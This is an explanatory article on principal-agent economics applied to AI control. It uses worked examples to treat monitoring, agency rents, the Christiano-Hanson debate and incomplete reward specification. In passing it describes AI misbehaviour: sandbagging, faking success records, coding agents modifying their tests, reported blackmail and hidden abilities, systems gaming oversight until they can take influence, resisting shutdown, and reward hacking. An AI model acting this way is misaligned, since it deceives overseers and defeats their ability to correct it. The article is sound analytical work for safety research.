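# Principal-agent models of AI control and the value of transparency

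## Delegation, hidden information and what a principal can see

A principal-agent model is a mathematical model of delegation. One party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, whose goals may differ from hers and who knows or does things she cannot observe. Solving the model shows which payments, rules or permissions serve the principal best. Economists developed these models from the late 1960s on to study insurance, employment and the running of firms. Since about 2017, researchers have applied them to artificial intelligence, with a person, a firm or a regulator as the principal and an AI system as the agent.

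People delegate because the agent can do something they can't, or can do it more cheaply. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that an agent needs some freedom of action for its better knowledge or skill to be useful to the principal, but that the same freedom lets it do damage when its goals differ from hers. She can't eliminate this risk by watching closely. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in the standard textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, quote the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that she chose the agent for its specialised knowledge and so can never hope to check its work completely.

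A principal can lack two main kinds of information about an agent. With hidden action, which economists also call moral hazard, she cannot observe what the agent does after she delegates. With hidden type, or adverse selection, she does not know the agent's goals or abilities when she delegates. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency*, gives an everyday example of each: a customer who orders groceries online cannot watch the grocer pick the items closest to expiry, and a hiring committee does not know how skilled an applicant is. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same definitions to AI agents that hand subtasks to one another, so the principal can also be an AI.

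### Conflict without secrets

According to Laffont and Martimort, a principal who sees everything relevant can offer a contract that controls the agent perfectly, even if the agent's objectives oppose hers. She names the action she wants, pays just enough for the agent to accept, and attaches a heavy penalty to anything else. The agent complies because she would see any departure. Economists call this outcome the first best, meaning the one the principal would get if she knew and controlled everything relevant. If the agent detests the task, she has to pay it more, but nothing else changes.

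So conflict alone does not create the problem. LaCroix argues that conflict isn't necessary for it either, using a toy case in which the principal picks a number, the agent has to guess it, and both get paid only if the guess is right. The agent will usually guess wrong even though their goals are identical.

The first-best benchmark requires more than observation. A principal who watches a theft that she can neither stop nor punish has full information but cannot achieve the first best. The agent must care about something she controls, and the rewards and penalties must be delivered. In the textbook model a court enforces them, which is why Laffont and Martimort treat separately the case where both parties know what happened but no court can verify it. More generally, the principal needs commitment, the power to bind herself in advance to a rule. Without commitment, she would rather not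 pay once the work is done, and an agent that foresees this will not do the work.

### One project, seen and unseen

In a simple example, a project pays the principal 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent takes care and 0.4 if it does not. Care costs the agent 10. The agent maximises its average income net of that cost, has no better offer elsewhere, and cannot be paid less than zero. If the principal pays the agent nothing, the agent takes no care and the principal keeps 40 on average.

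If the principal can see whether the agent takes care, she pays the agent 10 for taking care and nothing otherwise. The project then brings in 80 on average, so she keeps 70, which is the first-best outcome.

If the principal cannot see whether the agent takes care, she can only pay by results. With a bonus *b* for success, a careful agent expects 0.8*b* − 10 and a careless one expects 0.4*b*, so care is worth the agent's while only if *b* is at least 25. At that bonus, she pays 20 on average and keeps 60. The agent collects 20 for work that cost it 10. The extra 10 is the agency rent, which is what an agent gets beyond the least it would accept because the principal cannot see its care. The rent equals 0.4 × 25, the amount a careless agent would expect to collect by luck, because a careful agent must be left with at least that much after the cost of its work to make care worthwhile.

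Suppose the principal also has a monitor that catches half of all carelessness and never flags a careful agent, and she withholds the bonus whenever it catches something. A careless agent then gets the bonus only if the project succeeds and the monitor misses the carelessness, which has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The condition for care becomes 0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.2*b*, and the smallest bonus that induces care falls to 16.67.

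| What the principal sees | Payment offered | Average pay | Agency rent | She keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care itself | 10 for care | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Results, plus a monitor that catches half | 16.67 for success | 13.33 | 3.33 | 66.67 |
| Results only | 25 for success | 20 | 10 | 60 |

Transparency of the agent's actions is therefore worth at most 10 to the principal here, with diminishing returns. A monitor that catches a share *m* of carelessness leaves her with 80 − 20/(1 + *m*), so raising *m* from 0 to one half gains her 6.67, and raising it from one half to 1 gains another 3.33.

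In this project the rent only moves money from one party to the other, but a rent can also prevent care that would be worth having. Suppose success pays 40 instead of 100. If the principal can see care, she pays for it and keeps 32 − 10 = 22. If she can't, inducing care leaves her 32 − 20 = 12, while tolerating carelessness leaves her 16, so she gives up on care and 6 units of value are lost. Laffont and Martimort prove the general result that a principal who must leave a rent to get care will ask for care less often.

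The agent's rent depends on the floor under its pay. If the principal could fine the agent 10 for a failure and pay it 15 for a success, a careful agent would average 10, a careless one would average zero, and she would keep 70 without observing the agent's actions. Hidden action costs her nothing when the agent is indifferent to risk and can pay the fine. If the agent dislikes risk, hidden action costs her money even where fines are possible, because pay that varies with luck has to include a premium.

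Hidden type produces rents in a different way. Suppose the principal can again see whether an agent takes care, but care costs half of the agents 10 and the other half 4, and only the agent knows its own cost. If she offers a wage of 4, half of the agents take care and she keeps 58 on average. If she offers 10, they all take care and she keeps 70. She therefore offers 10, and the agents with low costs earn a rent of 6. If she knew each agent's cost, she would keep 73 on average.

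### Which signals are worth having

Real monitors are noisier than the one above, but even a very noisy monitor can be useful. Holmström (1979) proved in *Moral Hazard and Observability* that an additional signal is valuable to the principal if and only if it carries information about what the agent did that the results she already sees do not. This is now called the informativeness principle. Noise lowers the value of such a signal but never brings it to zero, provided the signal itself is free. The principal can tie a very small part of the agent's pay to the signal, which gives the agent a real incentive while requiring almost no extra pay to compensate for the added risk.

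The monitor passes this test because, among successful projects, it never flags a careful agent but flags half of the careless ones, so it adds information beyond success itself. The project example can be used to measure the value of that information. If *r* is the chance that a careless agent earns the bonus divided by the chance that a careful one does, the principal's average payment is 10/(1 − *r*). With results alone, *r* is 0.5 and she pays 20. With the monitor, *r* is 0.25 and she pays 13.33. If the monitor also wrongly flags a tenth of careful agents, *r* rises to about 0.28 and she pays 13.85. False alarms at that rate add about half a unit to her payment, which is little reason to discard the monitor.

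Some signals add no information about what the agent did. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the example of burglary insurance. It assumes that locking the door affects whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes. The policy should then charge the customer a fixed deductible after any break-in, regardless of the size of the loss, because the size gives the insurer no further evidence about whether the door was locked.

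Holmström also notes that a signal can be informative even if it isn't about the agent, because information about luck helps the principal infer effort. In the project example, suppose 40 percent of projects succeed whatever the agent does, 40 percent succeed only with care, and 20 percent fail regardless. Nobody knows beforehand which kind a given project is, but the principal finds out afterwards. She can then pay 25 only when a project of the second kind succeeds, since that success proves the agent took care. A careful agent earns 10 on average and a careless one earns nothing. The principal keeps 70 on average, as much as she would if she could see the agent's action.

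The principle has one large exception, which applies to this project. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability*, show that when pay cannot fall below zero, a signal helps only if it is informative in the cases where the agent would otherwise collect a bonus. A monitor that inspects only failures is therefore worthless to the principal here, because a failed project already pays the agent zero and she cannot pay it less on learning that the agent was careless. She gets the full 6.67 from a monitor that inspects only successes. The usual habit is to investigate disasters and leave successes unexamined. Holmström (1979) also suggested investigating only bad outcomes as one way to reduce monitoring, which works in his model because a bad outcome still leaves some pay to cut. If the principal can impose a further penalty after a failure,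 such as a fine or the loss of the next contract, investigating failures becomes valuable again. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2026) also find that informative signals go unused where limits on the contract, rather than the agent's dislike of risk, determine its form.

### Five things that can be transparent

Transparency is how much one party can see, and the word means little until someone says what is on view. With AI systems there are five candidates:

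- the agent's goals: did training leave a coding model aiming at working software, or only at passing the tests?
- its abilities: does a model that fails an exam in computer hacking lack the skill, or is it sandbagging, that is, deliberately doing worse on a test than it could?
- its actions: what did an AI agent do between receiving the instruction and handing back the finished report?
- the state of the world: does the contract that only the agent has read really contain the clause it describes?
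- the test itself: can the model tell an evaluation from real work?

What matters for the test is how much of it the agent can see, and the principal usually wants the agent to see less. She wants to see more of the other four herself, but she can learn little about the rest from seeing one. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the example of a system whose objective is perfectly specified but whose outputs nobody can effectively check.

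Korinek and Balwit describe a dualism between goals and actions, in which an agent's goals and environment determine its actions. The hidden-action model relies heavily on this. The principal in the project never saw the agent take care, but she knew it would because she knew what it wanted, how much effort care required and what it could do. The standard hidden-action model therefore assumes that the agent's goals are completely transparent to the principal.

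If the principal misjudges the agent's cost of care, offering a payment can leave her worse off than offering none. Suppose care costs the agent 12, but she believes it costs 10 and offers 25 for success. A careful agent would net 8 on average and a careless one 10, so the agent is careless. The project then succeeds 40 percent of the time, and she keeps 30 on average. She would have kept 40 if she had offered nothing.

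### When the agent is a machine

A principal can usually assume that employees want money and dislike hard work. She can't make an equally reliable assumption about a trained model, though she has some advantages with it that she lacks with employees.

First, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats rewards to AI agents as free and unbounded, since raising one need not cost any money. In training, a reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model. If the bonus in the project were of this kind, the principal would keep the whole 80 whether she set it at 25 or at 2,500, and the agency rent would cost her nothing. Her mistake about the cost of care would also stop mattering, because a bonus of 2,500 is enough even for an agent whose care costs 12.

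A larger reward cannot make up for rewarding the wrong thing, however. Suppose the agent can also skip the care and, at a cost of 5, make the record show a success whatever happened. Faking then earns it *b* − 5, while honest care earns 0.8*b* − 10. Faking earns more at every bonus, and the gap grows with the bonus. Holmström draws the same lesson from the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong and badly aimed incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts. An employer has a reason to keep bonuses small because they add to the wage bill. When rewards are free, that reason is gone, and the principal has to rely on knowing what to reward.

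Money does matter when the AI is a service that someone else sells. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) studies an AI agent that chooses between underlying models while the customer sees only the output. The agent's share of the proceeds determines which model it uses. A rent in that setting is an ordinary expense paid to the agent's owner.

A second difference is where the agent's goals come from. Economists normally take those goals as given and look for incentives to work around them. Korinek and Balwit say that the builder of an AI system has the more basic job of giving the agent its goals. They think this difference is smaller than it looks, because parents and military leaders also try to change what people want, and a principal falls back on incentives when she cannot "reprogram" the agent. A training reward is a form of reprogramming because it changes the agent that receives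 it, which a worker's bonus need not do.

Researchers disagree about how much control builders have over the AI they produce. LaCroix holds that a machine has no inherent values, only objective functions that people program into it, and that misalignment arises because nobody can write such a function completely and correctly. Bergemann and colleagues describe the goals and abilities of AI systems as by-products of training. A language model is first rewarded for predicting the next word, later training modifies those rewards in complicated ways, and the resulting preferences are often opaque. This account better describes current systems, whose builders choose the training signal and then have to find out what the model pursues. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) adds that an AI takes on goals from several sources, some of them contradictory, and mentions agents that resorted to blackmail or hid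 their abilities to avoid doing what the user wanted. An incomplete objective therefore leaves the principal with an agent whose type is hidden from her, even when she built it.

However, the principal has some powers that no employer has, such as copying the agent and testing it as often as she likes. Suppose she runs the project twice and pays only if both runs succeed. A careless agent succeeds in both with probability 0.16 and a careful one with probability 0.64, so *r* falls to 0.25, the same value as with the monitor, without anyone watching the agent. Ten runs reduce *r* to about 0.001 and the rent to almost nothing. This assumes that luck is independent across runs. If she uses the runs to test the agent before trusting it with real work, it also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real work.

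Bergemann and colleagues assume in their framework that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one. Passing a test therefore proves that the agent has the ability, but failing may mean either that it lacks the ability or that it is sandbagging. Repeating the test will not distinguish the two if every copy of the agent has the same reason to fail.

Finally, the principal can alter the agent. If taking care costs a worker 10, an employer has to pay for it. The owner of a model can instead try to retrain it until it has no preference for carelessness. If this works, the project needs neither a bonus nor a monitor. But she will judge the retraining by the agent's recorded successes, and an agent that has learned to fake the record will produce those too.

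## Does the economics of agency predict that machines will take large rents?

The argument over this question started with a forecast in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), which described two ways people could lose control of AI. In the first, people lose control gradually because machine learning makes it much easier to pursue what they can measure, such as reported crime, than what they care about, such as actual crime, and the two diverge as the systems get better at their jobs. In the second, which can end in a sudden breakdown, training happens to produce systems that try to expand their own influence. Such a system would score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence, and it would game whatever standard people used to weed it out. It would stay useful until some crisis left people unable to recover from many systems failing together, and only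 then stop cooperating.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that Christiano's story is about delegation but doesn't fit what economists know about it. He expects both the agents' rents and the principals' losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI does twice as much for people, they lose about twice as much to agency problems and still come out ahead. Christiano's story requires the losses to outgrow the gains by so much that people end up far worse off. Hanson knew of no support for that in the literature, whose models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest rents. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and says it is far from obvious that the child does worse when the advisers are smarter.

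### Why the models keep rents small

The project in the previous section fits Hanson's description and shows where the result comes from. Care costs the agent 10 and raises the principal's average return from 40 to 80, so she will pay at most 40 for it. Since 10 of that covers the agent's cost, the rent cannot exceed 30, however badly she monitors.

Suppose the outcome takes years to emerge, so the principal has to base pay on a review that passes 80 percent of careful work and 55 percent of careless work. The smallest bonus that induces care is 40. She pays 32 on average, the agent's rent is 22, and she keeps 48. Now suppose the review passes 70 percent of careless work instead. The bonus would have to be 100 and her average payment would be 80, so she does better to pay nothing, accept careless work and keep 40, which leaves the agent with no rent.

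Worse oversight therefore raises the agent's rent up to a point, beyond which both the rent and the agent's care disappear, so a small rent doesn't show that delegation is going well. Better oversight can restore the rent. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) reports an experiment in which the most expensive language model on offer was worth buying only when the customer could inspect the work. Such inspection can benefit the customer and also raise the provider's rent.

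The ceiling of 30 exists because the principal can decline to pay. A principal who understands the situation and can always walk away will never, on average, do worse by offering a contract than by offering none. Models with such a principal therefore cannot produce Christiano's outcome, whatever numbers are used. The models do derive modest rents, but they rule out catastrophe by assumption.

Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) disputes that assumption using Hanson's own example. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and then probably had him killed. Athitayawong, who became king of Ayutthaya at about ten, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong says that economists mostly study agents in places where strong institutions punish gross abuse. Their findings carry over to AI only if institutions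 or rivals can detect and punish abuse by AI, and he doubts that anyone can count on this.

One reader objected that Armstrong chose his cases selectively, and that the useful comparison is whether child rulers fell more often than adult ones. The objection is right, so Armstrong's list can't establish whether a wider gap in ability makes betrayal more likely. It does show that betrayal on this scale happens and that the economic models leave it out. Another reader pointed out that Hanson was comparing averages. Smarter agents might do better on average while their rare failures, which are what Christiano fears, do more damage.

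### The premises one at a time

The fullest examination is Carlier and Davidson (2020), *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They asked Christiano whether his story implies enormous rents, and he said no. In his view, ordinary rents make AI systems collectively rich. People probably get richer too, but they lose their share of influence over the future, and they become worse off in absolute terms only if a conflict follows. Agency rents include only what the agent extracts on the job, not harm it later does to the principal with its wages.

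In the project, for example, the principal keeps 60 and the agent's rent is 10 when she sees only results. If people spend 50 of their 60 and the agents save everything, the agents end up with half of all savings, even though no principal has made a bad deal. This requires agents that can keep their income. An AI accumulates nothing if its owner collects the money or switches it off after each task.

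Besides rents, Hanson counted "agency failure", where the principal gets less of what she wants even though the agent gains nothing extra. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes economists' standard breakdown of these costs from Jensen and Meckling's 1976 paper on the firm: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending to show good faith, and the residual loss from decisions that still differ from those she would make. All three concern the delegated task, so Hanson's wider measure also leaves out what agents do with their earnings afterwards.

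Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Carlier and Davidson think this assumption makes the models nearly useless for judging accidents in which an AI finds a harmful action that nobody foresaw. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett gave them an example. A principal rewards an agent for cutting carbon dioxide, believing that capturing and storing the gas is the only way to do it. But a chemical reaction that would kill everyone also works, and the agent would earn the reward for using it. Garrett suggested that economists rarely write models of this kind of unawareness because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumption. Hanson countered that ordinary employers are also unaware of many things, and that simple models such as supply and demand are still useful. But whether an AI has a dangerous option that its principal has missed depends on the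 AI, and a model that assumes the answer can't be used to find it.

This also weakens Hanson's point about perfectly rational agents. In the project, the agent reasons flawlessly but can only choose whether to take care. If it can also fake a success at a cost of 5, and the principal doesn't know this and offers the usual bonus of 25, the agent nets 20 instead of 10. The principal pays the bonus every time, though the project really succeeds only 40 percent of the time, and keeps 15 instead of 60. The agent is no more rational than before, but it has more options, which is much of what people mean when they worry about a more capable machine. The principal loses 45 while the agent gains only 10, so the rent understates the damage even on the job itself.

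### Are there models of a clever agent and a limited principal?

Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and had found two after consulting several contract theorists. The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could build such models, but usually study questions that call for a limited agent, such as a consumer dealing with a sophisticated firm.

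Hanson maintained that there are models with boundedly rational principals (those with limited powers of reasoning) and perfectly rational agents, and that these models show no huge added rents. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, asked which models he meant, having found none in the five review papers Hanson cited or through Google Scholar. Hanson sent a link to a search for "principal-agent", then another search and three papers. Dai replied that in all three papers, either only the agent was limited or both parties were equally limited. Hanson's claim may be true of the two papers that Carlier and Davidson found, but he did not support it in this exchange, and two papers are weak evidence for a claim about what "the literature" finds.

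Hanson also challenged his critics to produce a model in which a gap in ability creates large rents. *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) partly meets this challenge. Its agent knows of feasible actions that the principal has never thought of. Under some conditions, the agent keeps her unaware of relevant options, which makes it costlier for her to steer its choices and leaves her willing to grant it a higher rent. This result doesn't settle whether a gap in awareness can raise rents enormously, and knowing more options is not the same as reasoning better about everything.

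Results in this field also depend heavily on details. Carlier and Davidson quote a textbook as saying that "very few general results can be obtained about the form of optimal contracts". Hanson called this a stock complaint that people could make about any theory. The complaint has some merit here, though, because the size of the rent is in dispute and is sensitive to these details. In the project, the rent is 10 if the agent cannot pay a fine and zero if it can.

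Carlier and Davidson accept that the models depend on enforceable contracts and that a very powerful AI might break this assumption. They reply to Armstrong that if people could not enforce contracts with AIs, they would promptly notice and stop using them, so contracts are probably enforceable wherever AIs are in use. This reply works for failures that show up early and often, but not for the systems in Christiano's story, which keep every agreement until they can safely break one.

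### Would competition keep rents down?

Copying an AI is far easier than training another skilled worker, so a principal might have many agents bidding for each job. Carlier and Davidson cite Biais and Landier's argument in *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents* (2013) that a principal who could auction the job among otherwise identical agents would pick the one with the smallest incentive problem, and so pay the smallest rent. Dai suggested that bidding should eliminate rents altogether. In response, Carlier and Davidson softened their claim that AI agents would get some rents, saying instead that they could.

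In the project, competition removes the rent if agents have something to put at stake, but not if they can only offer to accept a smaller bonus. Suppose an agent offers to work for a bonus of 20 instead of 25. The agent would then net 6 by being careful and 8 by being careless, so the principal should reject the offer. Any bonus below 25 removes the reason to take care. If the agents have money, however, they can bid for the contract itself. Each would pay up to 10 in advance for a job with a rent of 10, and the principal would end up with the full 70.

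A principal choosing between different agents can't tell from a low bid which kind she is hiring. An agent whose care costs 4 needs a bonus of 10, which leaves it a rent of 4 and the principal 72. But an agent whose care costs 10 will accept the same bonus, take no care and collect 4 on average by luck. The principal needs to see the agents' costs, so the auction replaces one transparency problem with another. Copies of a single model offer her no choice, since every copy has the same incentive problem, and Hanson himself lists easy coordination among agents as something that makes agency harder.

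Biais and Landier's model gives less reason for hope than the auction argument. In it, agents choose how opaque to make their methods, and more opacity earns them more rent. Older managers earn low rents but compete only weakly with younger ones, because principals find it easier to motivate someone with a long career ahead.

A more favourable result comes from Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. A user has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world. Several AI models have relevant information, and each wants to influence her choice for its own ends. The models pay and receive nothing, so what competition can reduce here is the distortion in their advice. The result needs a condition on their goals: some weighted average of them must come close to hers. If *u* is her utility from action *a* in state *y*, and *U*ᵢ is that of model *i*,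 there must be non-negative weights *w*ᵢ adding up to 1 and a constant *c* such that, for every action and state,

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε.

No single model's objective has to be close to the user's. For example, a doctor might consult models built by rival drug companies. Each model's objective is to help the patient get well and also to sell its own company's drug. If every possible treatment belongs to exactly one company, the sales parts of the objectives add up to a constant, so the models' average objective matches the doctor's.

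Collina and colleagues then prove that in any equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model, provided such a model could get her to learn her best action. If any one provider switched to the advice a perfectly aligned model would give, the user would learn her best action and take it, so the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each likes the existing outcome at least as much as the one switching would produce. The existing outcome therefore scores at least as well on the weighted average of the providers' goals. Since that average is within ε of the user's goals, the existing outcome can be at most 2ε worse for her.

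The providers fix in advance how their models will respond to any conversation, and she must know these rules and the underlying probabilities before she starts. She does not need to see the models' goals. In another version, she tries every model and then signs up with the best one. This version drops the requirement about learning her best action, but a model's behaviour in the trial must still predict its behaviour afterwards.

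The condition on goals fails when the models share a bias. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe no drug, and each of two companies values selling its own drug at 0.2 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. Competition cancels the companies' preferences for one drug over the other, but both still favor prescribing a drug, so the average model prefers either drug to no drug by an extra 0.1. The smallest possible ε is then 0.05, and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.1.

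Collina and colleagues tested whether real models' errors cancel. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt and under 100 rephrasings of it, and a weighted mix of the rephrased versions matched the original much better than any one of them did. This is weak evidence about rival firms' products, because rephrasings of a prompt are bound to produce answers that scatter around the original's. Their comparison of language models' answers with people's answers to opinion surveys is stronger evidence, and there too a mix matched people's answers better than any individual model did.

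Market prices can also restrain agents that don't compete for the same job. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divide computing power between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing evaluations without solving the real problem. The owners know what the agents want but can't enforce how they use the computing power. When agents everywhere divert more, firms want less labour at the going wage. The supply of labour is fixed, so wages fall instead of employment, and each remaining unit of useful computing becomes more profitable. Because the agents care partly about profit, this discourages them from diverting more. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits all firms, and that loss reduces profits without reducing the agents' reward for the unauthorised task. The economy can then settle at either low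 or high diversion. Pinter finds only the low outcome at the central parameter values, but these came from asking language models for plausible numbers, so they are little more than a starting point.

### Pay, monitoring and enforcement

All of this assumes that a principal can influence the agent through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. The legal scholar Noam Kolt doubts this in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). An AI does not necessarily care about money, and designing it to care about its own resources would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to manage. Many AI failures also come from incompetence, which incentives cannot fix. Monitoring is expensive when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and people struggle to check systems built to outperform them. Other AIs could do the checking, but they may fail in the same ways. Fines and prison would not deter an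 agent that values neither money nor freedom, and shutting it down may be costly, or it may resist.

Kolt is more persuasive about agents in use than about agents in training, where a reward changes the model whether or not it cares about money. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages. This is possible, but only if the agent's behaviour responds to that incentive, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring the response instead of assuming it. Kolt himself notes that AI agents are easier to monitor in one respect, because developers can design them to keep detailed records automatically. But records of actions do not reveal everything the agent knows. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* adds that even if developers could in principle read all of an AI's internal information, doing so would take so many resources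 that much of it would stay hidden in practice.

A rent is something the agent values, so an agent that wants nothing the principal can give or withhold collects no rent. It can still do the work badly or do harm, so evidence that machines take small rents would not be evidence that people control them.

Agency theory is quite informative about the size of the rent on a particular task, which depends on how well the available evidence separates careful from careless work, what the agent can put at stake, and what the principal gives up by walking away. The theory cannot give one figure for AI in general, and Carlier and Davidson don't expect anyone to find one. Hanson was right that nothing in the standard models makes rents explode as agents become more rational. But those models assume that the principal knows all the agent's options and can refuse, while Christiano's forecast is about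 what happens when she doesn't know the options and can't refuse.

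## Machines given an incomplete objective

Suppose the principal writes the agent's reward herself, and the agent pursues exactly what she wrote. The agent's goals are then completely transparent to her. She can still end up worse off than if she had never switched the agent on, because the reward leaves out something she values.

Economists know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and a court could enforce all of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why people rarely write one. Even a seemingly complete agreement, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

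People leave some gaps in contracts because they didn't foresee a circumstance or didn't think it worth drafting a term for. Other gaps concern things that a court couldn't verify, or could verify only at great expense. The parties may also deliberately leave a matter open for renegotiation or for a judge because they expect to know more later, or one of them may keep quiet about a circumstance because raising it would reveal valuable information.

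Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find counterparts to most of these in the design of rewards. Designers don't think of everything, engineering time is expensive, and nobody knows how to train a machine on some of the things people care about. Designers may also plan to revise a reward after seeing what it produces. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle a few targets collecting points without finishing the race. A better-written reward would have prevented that failure, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that gaps of some kind are routine and largely unavoidable.

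### What fills the gaps

A person paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that appears in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. She expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. Courts, customs and working relationships supply the missing term. A robot with the same incomplete reward has none of these reasons to avoid the vase and knocks it over. A general rule against disturbing things wouldn't be enough, because the boxes might hold urgent medical supplies and the vase might be worthless, or the patients who need the supplies might consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a machine must be able to predict what the community would condemn and count that against an action.

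Machines have become much better at predicting what people want since 2018. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people can now convey to a computer both what their words mean and what they actually want. This is a fair objection to the idea that machines can't grasp an implied term, but it doesn't show that they will act on one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, mention reports of coding agents that modified the tests they were meant to pass, and an agent that can do this can probably also predict that its owner would object.

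Economists' remedy for rewards that cover only part of a job is to weaken them. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that it can be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because strong rewards for scores draw effort away from teaching that nobody can measure. But this works because teachers have other reasons to teach well. If a machine only maximizes its reward, halving the reward doesn't change what it does, because the same action still earns the most.

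### One missing attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem. The principal wants more of each of L attributes of the world, but the machine's reward depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. A resource constraint, C(*s*) ≤ 0, determines which states *s* of the world are possible. C rises with every attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine changes the world step by step until its reward is as high as possible.

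Suppose the owner of a video platform values revenue *x* and users' well-being *y* equally, so her utility is *x* + *y*. Revenue and well-being must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, a constraint from an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* by the philosopher Sven Neth (2026). The platform starts with revenue of 2 and well-being of 4. The owner rewards the machine for revenue alone because revenue is easy to measure. Assume the machine wastes nothing and gives up well-being only when this raises revenue.

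| Revenue | Well-being | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

At first the machine makes her better off, and at 3.32 it reaches the best possible state. It then keeps increasing revenue, which can always get slightly closer to 4.32 but never exceed it. Each further gain reduces well-being by more than the last, and the decline stops only when well-being reaches its lower bound.

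Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two conditions guarantee this result. First, for every utility level *u*, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and give the principal at least *u* must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or bad for the principal. Second, the lowest value an omitted attribute can take must be low enough. The principal's utility then ends at or below *u*, whichever J attributes she chose and whatever route the machine takes.

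The platform shows why. Take *u* = 0. Among the possible states worth at least 0 to the owner, the highest revenue is about 4.318, with well-being at −4.318. Any possible state with more revenue than that is worth less than 0 to her. If well-being can fall further, the machine will trade a little more of it for revenue and end up in one of those states. The same argument works for any other *u*.

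Their own example is milder. A recommender system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers' utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. A system rewarded only for the sum of the first two pushes each of those to 7.07 and the others to zero, for a total utility of 14.1, while an equal split would give 20. Utility can't fall without limit here, because a large negative value uses up as much of the 100 as a large positive one.

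### Two repairs, and what she must see

One fix is to forbid the machine from changing anything that the reward omits. On the platform, this makes the machine safe but useless, because revenue of 2 and well-being of 4 already use up the whole resource, so revenue can't rise while well-being stays at 4. If well-being had started at 3, revenue could have risen to 3.58, raising utility from 5 to 6.58.

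With this repair, the owner doesn't have to watch the omitted attributes herself, but something has to detect changes in attributes that nobody listed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult. Researchers have tried penalising changes to the world in general, but that has the same problem as the rule about vases.

The other repair is to update the reward while the machine is in use. The owner checks the state of the world at regular intervals, then keeps the reward, replaces it or switches the machine off. This doesn't help if the machine might destroy a great deal of well-being for a trivial gain in revenue, because the owner's only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, like the one in the table, which sacrifices an attribute omitted from the reward only as far as increasing the reward requires.

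She should then reward the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the extra utility that she gets from one more unit of the resource spent on that attribute:

sensitivity of attribute *i* = (∂U/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂C/∂*s*ᵢ).

At the start, the platform's revenue is four times as sensitive as its well-being, so rewarding revenue is correct. The two sensitivities become equal at 3.32, where she should stop rewarding revenue. Each reward is reliable only near the state for which she chose it, so the machine must not change the world much between her checks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the process converges on the best possible state if she combines the two repairs, rewarding the most and least sensitive attributes while the machine holds all the others fixed.

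Neth objects that this requires her to measure every attribute and its sensitivity, and that if she could do that she would hardly need an incomplete reward. The objection is strong when she left an attribute out because nobody can measure it, since updating the reward can't fix that omission. It is weaker when she just didn't think of the attribute. The owner of the vase may never have thought to list it, but she will notice when it breaks and can then update the reward.

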